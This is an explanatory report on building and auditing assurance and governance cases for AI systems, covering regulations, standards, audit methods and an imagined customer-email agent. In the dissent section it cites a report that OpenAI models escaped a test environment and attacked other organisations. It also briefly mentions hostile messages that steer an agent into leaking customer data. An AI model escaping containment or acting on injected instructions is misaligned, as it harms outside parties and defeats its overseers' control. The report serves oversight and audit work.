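# Writing and auditing assurance cases for AI systems: what they must contain, and how gaps are found and closed

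## What an assurance case is

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a stated claim about a system holds in a stated context. Engineers have for decades written assurance cases for nuclear power stations, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft, usually to convince a regulator that the risk of a major accident is acceptably low. In the last few years, AI developers, government institutes and academics have begun to adapt the method to AI systems.

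### Claim, argument and evidence

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses Britain's nuclear sites, defines the three parts in *Safety cases*, its guidance for inspectors dated June 2026. A claim is an assertion that the operator can show to be true with appropriate confidence. The evidence is the facts that support the claim, such as test results, calculations and operating records, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the two. One sample claim is that nuclear fuel will keep its radioactive products contained, both when the plant is running normally and during the faults that the operator anticipates. Large claims usually rest on smaller ones, so a full case is shaped like a tree, which can be drawn in several notations.

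An AI example can be much smaller. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) lists things that organisations commonly assert about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using software tools), among them that a person approves every external email. For an imaginary company whose agent answers customers, a case for that claim might run:

- Claim: no email that the agent drafts leaves the company until a member of staff has approved it.
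- Argument: the agent has no mail account. Its drafts go into a queue, the queue releases a draft only after a staff member logs in and approves it, and the agent has no other way to send anything.
- Evidence: the permissions on the mail server, the results of engineers' attempts to get a draft past the queue, and three months of logs in which every sent email matches an approval.

A folder of test reports would contain only the last line. Its reader could confirm that the engineers' attempts failed and still not know what the company concludes from that, or which result would change that conclusion. A checklist would have a ticked entry such as "human approval in place" but give no reason to believe that the approval step can stop anything. A system card, which is a developer's published description of a model and its tests, is even less like an assurance case, because the developer of the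 model behind this agent doesn't know about the company's queue. The card might report how often the model obeyed malicious instructions hidden in a message, which is useful evidence but for a more general question than whether this company controls its outgoing mail. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), writing from a safety engineering perspective in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that developers present their risk reductions in system cards implicitly. An assurance case has to state the reasoning explicitly.

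Writing the reasoning down lets other people challenge it. Suppose the agent can also create calendar invitations, which can carry free text to anyone outside the company. Every test report in the folder is still accurate, but the words "no other way" are false, so the argument fails. Assurance engineers call a specific objection of this kind a defeater. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes an older description of assurance cases as giving "defeasible reasons" for believing a claim, meaning reasons that are good until somebody finds a fact that overturns them.

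### Safety cases and governance cases

A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Britain's Ministry of Defence, in a definition that Feakins and colleagues quote, asks for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for one application in one operating environment. The claim is only that the system is "acceptably" safe because no system is absolutely safe. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety engineers at the University of York, therefore advised authors to argue that the risks are under control and to mark where they are not yet. Haddon-Cave, who had led an inquiry into a fatal military air crash, endorsed that advice in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017).

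The main claim of a governance case is that an organisation controls its AI system. This means that named people decide how to use the system and can stop it, that somebody checks what it does, and that all this happens in practice. The term is newer than "safety case" and has no settled definition, but the idea has precedents. Under ONR's guidance, the operator of a nuclear site with several facilities may write a site-wide case and use it to show that its own structure, resources and safety management are adequate. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) also extended assurance cases to any property of an AI system that can be backed by evidence, such as explainability or data integrity.

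The two kinds overlap. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, a history and defence of the method by an Australian offshore safety official, held that a safety case is flawed if it covers the technical side at the expense of the managerial side, or the reverse. Separating them is still practical for AI, because a company that uses another firm's model often knows little about the model's insides but can know everything about its own approvals, permissions and stop procedures. It must not present the second kind of case as if it were the first, because even with a working stop button and a trained person beside it, the system may do its damage before that person can press it.

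Organisational claims also tend to be vague. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* says that a claim can't be checked unless it states the policy it refers to, its scope, the records that would settle it, and who writes those records. A claim about the email agent would therefore have to state whether a calendar invitation counts as an email and whether the agent keeps its own log.

### Where the method came from

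The first formal safety cases were for British nuclear power, and Feakins and colleagues date them to 1965. The Nuclear Installations Act of that year requires a licence to operate a nuclear installation and lets the regulator attach conditions to that licence, as ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* sets out. One of those conditions requires a safety case.

Chemical plants followed. Wilkinson traces the British regulations of 1984 back to an explosion at Flixborough in England, which killed 28 people in 1974, and the disaster at Seveso in Italy two years later, which led to a European directive. The regulations required manufacturers to write a safety report on their dangerous substances, the accidents that could happen and the measures against them. Offshore oil came under similar rules only after fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July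 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, recall that the first was to require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. Regulations came in 1992, and Hudson (1994), in *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*, told the industry that after November 1995 it would be an offence to run an installation without an approved case.

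The armed forces also adopted the method, and by 2014 about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in one common graphical notation. Software assurance now has its own international standards, the ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 series, and *Argument-based assurance cases*, from Britain's data protection regulator (the ICO), refers readers to them. Safety cases spread to the most capable general-purpose AI in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers use them to explain why their systems are safe enough, under both company policies and government rules, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda that year. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their safety frameworks.

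### Why regulators who set goals ask for a case

A regulator can tell an industry either what to do in detail or what to achieve. Wilkinson gives a British example of each. Under regulations of 1965, nobody could use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. An inspector can check compliance with that rule using a checklist. Under the Factories Act 1961, every dangerous part of machinery had to be "securely fenced", and the factory had to work out which parts were dangerous and what counted as secure.

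Two factories may meet a goal of the second sort in quite different ways, so a standard list doesn't help the inspector. Somebody has to explain why this fence on this machine is enough, and that explanation, which is best made by the people who run the machine because they know it best, is called a safety case. Hopkins (2012), in *Explaining “Safety Case”*, stresses that the word "case" is meant literally, since the company makes a case to the regulator, who accepts or rejects it. According to ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)*, most British nuclear licence conditions also set goals and leave the specifics to the dutyholder, the organisation with legal responsibility for safety.

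The usual goal is to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable". On the leading legal reading, an operator must take an effective precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk. Hopkins illustrates the effect of such a duty with a dispute over BP's Texas City refinery. In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator proposed $87 million in new fines, in part over relief valves that fell short of a petroleum industry standard. BP replied that the standard was only a recommended practice and that the existing valves at most American refineries also fell short of it. Under a general duty to reduce risk, that reply would have done little to help BP, because the court would have asked whether the company had done everything reasonably practicable.

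Once the regulator accepts a safety case, the operator's account of its controls becomes binding, and Wilkinson notes that running the plant any other way is then an offence. Companies under this system are therefore not regulating themselves. An AI developer that writes a safety case under its own voluntary policy makes the same kind of argument but is not legally bound by it.

### Who writes, who owns and who checks

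Five roles recur in assurance cases. The author assembles the case. The risk owner answers for the residual risk, which is the risk left after controls, and either accepts it or pays for more controls. An internal reviewer, who works for the same organisation but did not write the case, looks for flaws in it before anyone relies on it. An external auditor examines it from outside. The regulator, where there is one, decides whether the activity may go ahead. A company that hires an author still owns the case. In ONR's guidance, legal responsibility stays with the dutyholder, which must understand what its contractors write and involve the people who will use the case.

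The Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, is the standard example of what goes wrong when only the first role is filled. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. Haddon-Cave found that the original manufacturers had written the aircraft's entire safety case. The crews and engineers at its home base had taken no part, and most did not know the document existed. The sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session, with about 40 per cent of the risks still open or poorly mitigated, including the fatal one. Hopkins adds that no external regulator saw the document.

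The word "audit" needs a definition because people in AI use it loosely. The EU's railway agency, ERA, reproduces the definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which describes an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria. Auditors must not be responsible for what they audit. The criteria can come from a law, a standard or the organisation's own policies. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) distinguish internal audits (first party), audits of a supplier or other partner (second party), and audits for certification or under a statute (third party).

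Evaluating a model is a narrower job than auditing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies, uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a system, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. An audit may draw on both. Testers evaluating the email agent would count how often a hostile message gets it to draft a reply containing another customer's data. An auditor would check whether the testers used the version now in service, whether the company left any failures out of its report, and whether the staff who approve the drafts read them. The answers are mostly in records that companies do not publish, so *Frontier AI Auditing* makes access to non-public information part of its definition of an audit.

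Usage varies, however. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for the examination of a system's outcomes, and "assurance" when the examiner also looks at the processes that produced them. A buyer offered "an audit" should therefore ask what it covers and how deep it goes. Haddon-Cave cites a former railway inspector who told an earlier inquiry that auditors tended to chase paper trails when they should have been checking what happened on the ground, and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

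### Why AI is harder to argue about

The classical safety case suits a machine that engineers build to a specification. They know its parts and can work through how each might fail, and the argument stays valid until somebody changes the design. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and concludes that modern AI undermines most of these conditions. It also notes that older safety cases dealt with probabilities, human error and gradual drift. With AI, much of the uncertainty arises after the system exists.

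Developers train a large model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and find out afterwards what it can do. A claim that the model cannot do something dangerous therefore tends to rest on testers having looked for the ability and not found it. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers have settled for this too easily. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that clean test flights alone would never be enough. They want the case to start before training, with choices that make a hazardous ability less likely to appear. This is a fair demand, and developers can record such choices with little effort. But nobody can yet derive a model's behaviour from its training the way an engineer derives a part's strength from its drawing, so AI assurance cases will rely more on tests of the finished product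 than aviation cases do.

Testing is also difficult because many tasks have no agreed right answer. Lee and colleagues' case study is an AI system for evaluating government tenders. Competent officials may rank the same bids differently, so there is no agreed ranking to check the system against. Assurance case authors instead argue that the system does no worse than the people or software it replaces. But usually nobody certified those either, in which case the argument is weak until someone measures the old process as well.

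The third difficulty is that the system may change after the case is written. Flight software stays frozen after certification, but when a company builds on another firm's language model, the supplier may update the model without the company's consent or even notice. The argument about the email queue would survive such an update because it depends on permissions that the company sets, but a claim that the agent's replies are accurate would not, because every test behind it measured the old model. Where possible, an author should base the important claims on parts that the organisation controls, and should name the model version in all the others. The company's own changes to prompts, tools and retrieved documents also need monitoring, because they affect what the model does. The calendar function that defeated the email argument could easily have been added as a routine upgrade.

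## What laws, standards and agreements require in writing

Few rules that apply to AI use the term "safety case". Most require an organisation to describe its procedures or keep certain records, and an author can satisfy many of them in full without stating any argument. Only a few require a written reason for accepting the remaining risk.

The rules that apply to an organisation depend on its role. New laws in three American states apply to companies that train the largest models, known as frontier models. These laws don't cover the company with the email agent, because it builds on somebody else's model. It is more likely to face the EU's rules on high-risk uses, a customer who wants to see an ISO certificate, or a standard specific to its industry.

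### State laws on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists what they must write:

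- A frontier AI framework, published on the company's website, describing how the company approaches ten subjects. These include its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using its own models internally.
- A transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, summarising the risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. A system card can serve as this report.
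- A regular summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. This goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

These requirements are all for descriptions. The section requires a company to give a justification only when it materially changes its framework or redacts a document, not when it releases a model. The closest requirement for releases is to describe how the company reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when deciding to deploy. A developer could comply by summarising its tests accurately without explaining why it thought the results were good enough.

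The framework still has legal force, because the developer must comply with whatever it has published. An offshore operator must likewise follow its safety case once the regulator accepts it. California doesn't require a regulator to accept the framework, so the developer sets its own standard. The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

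*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing California's SB 53, explains the reasoning behind the law's approach. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies then verify what the companies say. According to the guide, one of the choices California faces in implementing the law is how detailed a framework should be. Until the state decides, an author would do well to write each statement so that an outsider could test it.

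New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Cooley (2026) finds that it shares California's core duties: a framework, transparency and risk reporting, and reports of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also, in effect, register by disclosing details about themselves and naming responsible contacts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that neither New York nor California requires an independent audit.

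Illinois requires annual audits of large developers under SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Law firms give different start dates because the duties begin in stages. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

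The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, prohibits the developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's signed report must cover its methods, its conflicts of interest, any material deviations from the law, and the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the developer's framework.

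The audit covers compliance with the act's section on frameworks and reports. The auditor doesn't have to give an opinion on whether a model is safe, so a developer that sets undemanding thresholds and follows them could receive a clean report. But the same section bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor who reads it literally would also have to check whether the company's public claims about its models are true. The first reports should show how auditors interpret the section.

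The state sees less than the auditor does. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the emergency management agency. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. The developer must keep that version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

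### The EU code of practice

Of the rules for frontier developers, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a safety case. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in another way that they meet the underlying duties in the EU's AI Act. Those duties have bound developers of the most capable general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

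Signatories write a Safety and Security Framework for the company and a Safety and Security Model Report for each model. They send the Model Report to the Commission's AI Office, usually by the time the model reaches the market. The report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards. It must also justify the conclusion that the risks are acceptable and name foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. In an assurance case, the conclusion would be the claim, the justification would be the argument, and the conditions would be defeaters that the developer already knows about.

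OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to documenting in a Model Report why a model's risks are acceptable and what could undermine that reasoning. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as further training or a serious incident, has materially undermined the basis for its decision, it will reassess the risk and update the report as appropriate. For its most capable models, it will consider an update every six months even without such grounds. The framework is public, but readers cannot use it to check the argument for a particular model, because it describes only the method, and the reasoning is in the Model Report.

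### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: each company sets up internal controls over its frontier models, an internal team checks whether the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator checks this too, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

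The accord had no dates until the White House published some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

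This order of events is awkward for an auditor because an audit measures something against set criteria, and the company hires the auditor a month before its own minimum standards are due. The board committee may also meet before the auditor has found anything, since, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditor's job is unclear too. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls work, but according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will hire one "to monitor model safety", which is closer to evaluation. A company could arguably meet the commitment by hiring a firm that tests models but never checks who can stop a release.

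The accord also does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who may provide it, but the Illinois act shows that legislators can write such rules in a few paragraphs. A developer that wants its accord audit to be credible could adopt the Illinois terms now, about a year before it has to.

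### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk because of their use. An agent that answers customers' emails would probably not qualify, whereas one that screens job applicants would. Article 11 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to prepare technical documentation before doing so and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents:

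- the system's purpose, version, design and development, including the main design choices and the reasons for them;
- the data used in training and testing, and signed and dated test reports;
- the system's limits, foreseeable unintended outcomes, human oversight and cybersecurity measures;
- an explanation of why the chosen performance measures suit the system;
- the risk management system, later changes, the standards applied, the declaration of conformity and the plan for monitoring the system in use.

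The Annex IV documentation is mainly a set of records with pieces of argument in it. It has to demonstrate compliance, and under Article 9 the provider must judge the residual risk acceptable, but nothing requires the provider to state one top-level claim and set out the reasoning that supports it. An author who starts from a safety case can fill in Annex IV easily. Writing a safety case from Annex IV documentation is harder, because the list has no place for the reasoning that connects a test report to the decision to accept the risk.

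For most high-risk uses, the provider checks its own documentation and signs a declaration of conformity. An outside "notified body" is involved for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already need outside approval. The provider must keep the file for ten years, and authorities can ask to see it. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

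### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a voluntary standard for how an organisation manages its AI. The organisation must write an AI policy, assess the risks and impacts of its AI systems, and keep records of staff competence, monitoring, internal audits, management reviews and corrections. It must also write a "statement of applicability" that gives a reason for including or leaving out each control on the standard's list. An independent certification body audits all this, typically on a three-year cycle with a shorter visit every year.

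A certificate shows that the auditors found a working management system that met the standard within a stated scope, but not that any particular AI system is safe or accurate. An organisation can assess a risk by the prescribed process, record the result and accept a level of harm that a customer would not. The scope may also leave out the product the customer is buying, so a reader should ask for the scope and the statement of applicability along with the certificate. In a governance case, a certificate is good evidence that the organisation assigns responsibilities and follows up problems, but the claim that somebody can stop the email agent needs evidence about that agent.

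OpenAI describes its approach to AI risk as "informed by" ISO 42001, which doesn't mean that an auditor has certified it. It does cite certification for information security, but to a different standard, ISO 27001. Some newer schemes add technical tests. Desai describes one from the American accountants' institute and the company AIUC that combines SOC 2, an established examination of a firm's controls, with a certificate for AI agents that includes retesting every quarter.

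### Hospitals and driverless cars

Software suppliers to the NHS in England have had to write safety cases since long before the current wave of AI. Two mandatory standards apply, DCB0129 to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the hospital or other body that puts the software into use. Each requires the organisation to keep a hazard log, write a clinical safety case report that argues from evidence that the system is safe enough, and appoint a clinical safety officer to approve the work. The officer must be a registered clinician with training in risk management. NHS England has been reviewing both standards, so authors should check for the latest version.

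The two cases cover the same hazards but may need different controls and evidence. Suppose a hospital buys an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. The manufacturer's hazard log would include the possibility that a draft omits a drug allergy, with test results showing how often that happens. The hospital's log would include the same hazard, but its main control might be that the doctor reads every draft before signing. The hospital would then need its own evidence that doctors have time to do this, because the manufacturer can't supply it. No regulator approves each case in advance, so much depends on whether the buyer reads the manufacturer's report and how firmly the two safety officers do their jobs.

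UL 4600 is the main standard for driverless car safety cases. The American safety organisation UL first published it in 2020, and it is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes it binding. It requires a full safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, and lists many topics that the author must either address or justify leaving out. It doesn't prescribe a pass mark, a number of test miles or a particular technology. An independent assessor must review the case, but may work for the same company if sufficiently separate from the project.

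Aurora, which makes self-driving lorries, published the outline of its safety case in 2021. The top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, supported by claims that they are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. An outsider can use the outline to check whether the company has left out a kind of risk, but an auditor would need access to the evidence, which is mostly internal, to judge whether the claims are true.

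### One case or a file for each rule

An organisation may fall under several of these rules at once:

| Rule | Status and dates | Main documents | Argument required? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law since 1 January 2026 | Framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries | No | Attorney general, after the event |
| New York RAISE Act | Law from 1 January 2027 | Much the same, plus registration details | No | Attorney general, after the event |
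| Illinois SB 315 | Law; disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 | Much the same, plus an annual audit report | No | Independent auditor; the state receives a redacted report |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary route to meeting a law in force since 2 August 2025 | Framework, Model Report | Yes | EU AI Office |
| White House accord | Voluntary; 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Roadmap, minimum control standards, reports to the board | No | External auditor or evaluator; board committee |
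| EU AI Act, Article 11 | Law from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Annex IV technical documentation | In part | Usually the provider; sometimes a notified body |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary; published 2023 | Policy, risk and impact assessments, statement of applicability | Only for the choice of controls | Certification body |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Mandatory for the NHS in England; in force | Hazard log, clinical safety case report | Yes | Clinical safety officer; NHS buyer |
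| UL 4600 | Voluntary; published 2020 | Full safety case | Yes | Independent assessor |

The author can write a separate file for each rule, or write one case and map its parts to the different requirements. OpenAI (2026) took the second approach in its Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May, which it presented as an explanation of how its practices align with both California's law, SB 53, and the EU code. The document is both OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the code. OpenAI's Model Report also serves as the Californian transparency report, and the framework uses "systemic risk" to cover both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks.

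The main advantage is consistency. Separate files start to contradict each other as different teams update them. If two files disagree about a safeguard, at least one is wrong, and under the state laws that error could amount to a misleading statement. Mapping also saves work when a new law copies an old one, as Illinois copied most of California's list.

Mapping has drawbacks, however. OpenAI includes harmful manipulation in its framework, which is a risk in the EU code but not among California's catastrophic risks, and admits that its approach to it is still exploratory. Because California requires a developer to comply with its published framework, a commitment made for the EU code arguably becomes enforceable in California too. A cautious lawyer might prefer two narrower documents. Responsibility is also split between OpenAI's American operating company, which answers for the Californian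 law, and its Irish subsidiary, which answers for the code and whose board oversees risk for EU purposes. OpenAI also still maintains its older Preparedness Framework, which uses its own definitions and goes beyond the legal minimum in places, so even here mapping has not produced a single document.

For most organisations, it is sensible to keep one internal case and produce from it whatever each rule requires. The author keeps a table that matches each legal clause to the claim that addresses it, the evidence, the person responsible and the next due date. The published versions can then be shorter than the case but cannot contradict it. Since most of the rules don't require an argument, the internal case has to follow the ones that do, such as the EU code or UL 4600. Separate cases make sense where different organisations have their own duties, as with the hospital and the maker of its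 scribe, because each has to argue from facts that only it can establish.

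## What a governance case must contain for an auditor to rely on it

An auditor can rely on a governance case only if each part of it leads to a record, or to something the auditor can try in person. No standard fixes the contents of such a case, but these eleven parts cover most of what an auditor will ask about:

| Part of the case | What the auditor asks | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|---|
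| System and version | What exactly is running today? | Settings exported from the live system: model version, instructions, tools, permissions |
| Use and limits | Who uses it, for what, and what is off limits? | Written scope, compared with usage logs |
| Claim and acceptance criteria | Which result would show that the claim is false? | Criteria with an earlier date than the tests |
| Hazards and controls | What could go wrong, and what prevents it? | Hazard log; tests of the important controls |
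| Authority to approve, block or stop | Can the named people do it, and have they? | Signed delegation, account permissions, past refusals, stop drills |
| Change control | Did every change go through approval? | Complete change history, matched to approvals |
| Monitoring and incidents | Who would notice a failure, and what happened last time? | Alerts with response times; incident log with fixes |
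| Assumptions | What has to stay true for the argument to hold? | Contracts, staffing figures, an owner for each assumption |
| Dissent | Who disagreed, and what answer did they get? | The objection in the objector's own words, with the reply |
| Residual risk | Who accepted it, and could that person have refused? | Signed, dated acceptance with an expiry date |
| Index of evidence | Where is the original, and who keeps it? | Date, source, custodian and system version for each item |

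### The system, its use and the claim

The software behind a product name such as "customer service agent" may change every week, so the company whose agent drafts emails for staff to approve would need to record which model and version it uses, what instructions it gives the model, and which tools and documents the agent can access. A dated export from the live system is the best evidence, because the auditor can compare it with the settings on the day of the visit. Some suppliers offer a model under a general name that always refers to their latest release. A company that uses such a name may not know which version wrote last month's emails, and should either use a fixed version or acknowledge the weakness in the case.

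The statement of use covers who may use the agent, for which tasks, and what it must not do, such as promise refunds. The auditor then searches the logs for anything outside those limits, perhaps a sales team that has started using the agent to send offers. Vague limits make this hard. For example, OpenAI applies the risk process in its Frontier Governance Framework to covered models deployed externally, and "in some cases internally" for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. An auditor would have to ask which internal deployments count and who decides.

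An acceptance criterion is a test that the claim could fail. "Staff can stop the agent promptly" doesn't contain one. OpenAI published a better example on 18 November 2026, when it described its safeguards from training to release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. One of them halts a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to the Japanese report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). An auditor can give the instruction and time the result. The case would still have to explain why 35 seconds is fast enough, since an agent can issue many commands in that time. The company should also set its criteria before it runs the tests, so that it can't choose ones the results already meet.

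### Hazards, authority and changes

A good way to check a hazard log is the "walkthrough" used in financial auditing. *AS 2201*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's (PCAOB) standard on auditing internal controls, recommends that auditors follow one transaction from its origin to the accounts, using the same documents and software as the staff and questioning staff at each important step. For the email agent, the auditor would follow one customer's message from the inbox to the sent reply, ask at every step what could go wrong, and check whether the log already lists it. This can reveal hazards that people would miss in a meeting. For example, staff might be approving drafts on phones that cut off the last few lines.

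Under the same standard, the auditor only has to test the important controls, and can skip redundant ones unless redundancy is itself an objective. It often is for AI developers, who tend to argue that if one safeguard fails, another will prevent the harm. OpenAI's November statement, for example, describes its approach as "defense in depth". A case that relies on layers of safeguards needs a test of each layer and some reason to think that a single fault, such as a stolen administrator password, wouldn't disable several layers at once.

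The case must name the people who have authority to approve or block a release or to stop the agent, along with their deputies, and the auditor compares those names with the permissions in the system. The head of customer service, for example, may have written authority to stop the agent but no account that can do it. The auditor can test this with a drill by asking whoever is on duty on a Saturday evening to stop the agent. Past refusals are also useful evidence. If an approver has signed 200 releases and refused none, all 200 may have been good, but the auditor should pick a few and ask what the approver looked at.

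Change control has to cover everything that can alter the agent's behaviour, including small changes such as an upgrade to the calendar function. Urgent fixes need their own procedure, usually approval within a day after the fix is made. Without one, staff will bypass the normal process in an emergency, when mistakes are most likely.

### Monitoring, assumptions and dissent

The case should state who receives alerts, how soon they must respond and what they can do without asking permission. The incident log shows what went wrong and what the company changed as a result. If the log is empty after a year of heavy use, the company probably wasn't recording incidents.

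According to ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, reconstructing an incident takes more than the saved prompts and answers that many companies rely on. In its example, an employee asks an internal assistant about executive pay and gets a correct answer, drawn from data that the employee had no right to see. The transcript doesn't show this failure. To find it, an investigator needs to know who made the request, what data the system retrieved and whether that person was allowed to use it, which safeguards were in force, and which model and configuration were active at the time. Companies have to set up this logging in advance, because they can't recover the information later.

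Assumptions are facts that the argument needs but the company may not control. The email company assumes that its supplier will give notice before changing the model, and that staff have time to read each draft. The contract is evidence for the first assumption, and workload figures are evidence for the second. A reviewer who approves 90 drafts an hour has 40 seconds to read each one and the customer's original message. Each assumption needs an owner who watches for signs that it has stopped being true.

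A case should also record who disagreed with it and give their objections in their own words, because a summary by the case's author tends to soften them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives about weak security months before OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked other organisations. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. Anyone signing a case that included those emails and the reply would have had to decide whether meeting a release date was a good enough reason to go ahead.

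### Residual risk and the index

The person who accepts the residual risk should have the power to refuse it, either by delaying the release or by paying for more controls. The acceptance needs a signature, a date before the release, a plain description of what could still happen, and an expiry date. An auditor will often ask the signatory in an interview what they accepted. A director who can't answer signed without understanding the risk, as may have happened with the Nimrod.

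The index lists every piece of evidence with its date, source, the system version it refers to, the claim it supports and the custodian who keeps the original. The auditor picks some entries and asks for the originals, then asks for records that ought to exist but aren't listed, such as failed tests. If the company refuses access, the auditor may not be able to finish. Under PCAOB rules, an auditor can give an opinion on a company's controls only if nobody has restricted the auditor's work, and must otherwise decline to give one or withdraw.

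### Whether a control exists, would work and did work

"We have a release approval process" could mean that a written policy exists, that the process would stop a bad release, or that it has been stopping bad releases all year. Auditors test these three claims separately because each needs different evidence.

AS 2201 distinguishes between testing a control's design and testing its operation. To test the design, the auditor asks whether the control would prevent or detect the problem if people with the necessary authority and competence operated it exactly as prescribed. To test the operation, the auditor checks whether such people do operate it that way. Before either test, an auditor needs to check that the control exists.

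A SOC 2 examination covers all three questions. In a Type 2 report, management must assert that the description matches the system it "designed and implemented", that the controls were suitably designed, and that they operated effectively throughout the period (*Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations*, 2022). The auditor gives an opinion on all three assertions and lists the tests and their results. A Type 1 report gives no opinion on whether the controls operated effectively. It applies to a single date (Bourke, 2016, *Explaining the 3 faces of SOC*), while a Type 2 report usually covers six to twelve months (Wolters Kluwer, 2022).

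Buyers of AI products should also check two limits on what a SOC 2 report covers. The criteria are security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, so a company can get a clean report even if its agent gives terrible advice. A company that relies on another firm's services may also describe them using the "carve-out method", which leaves that firm's controls outside the examination. If that firm supplies the model, the report may cover very little of the product's AI.

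Suppose the email company requires approval for every release. No change to the agent goes live until the operations director, who is not one of the developers, has read the test results and approved the change in the deployment tool.

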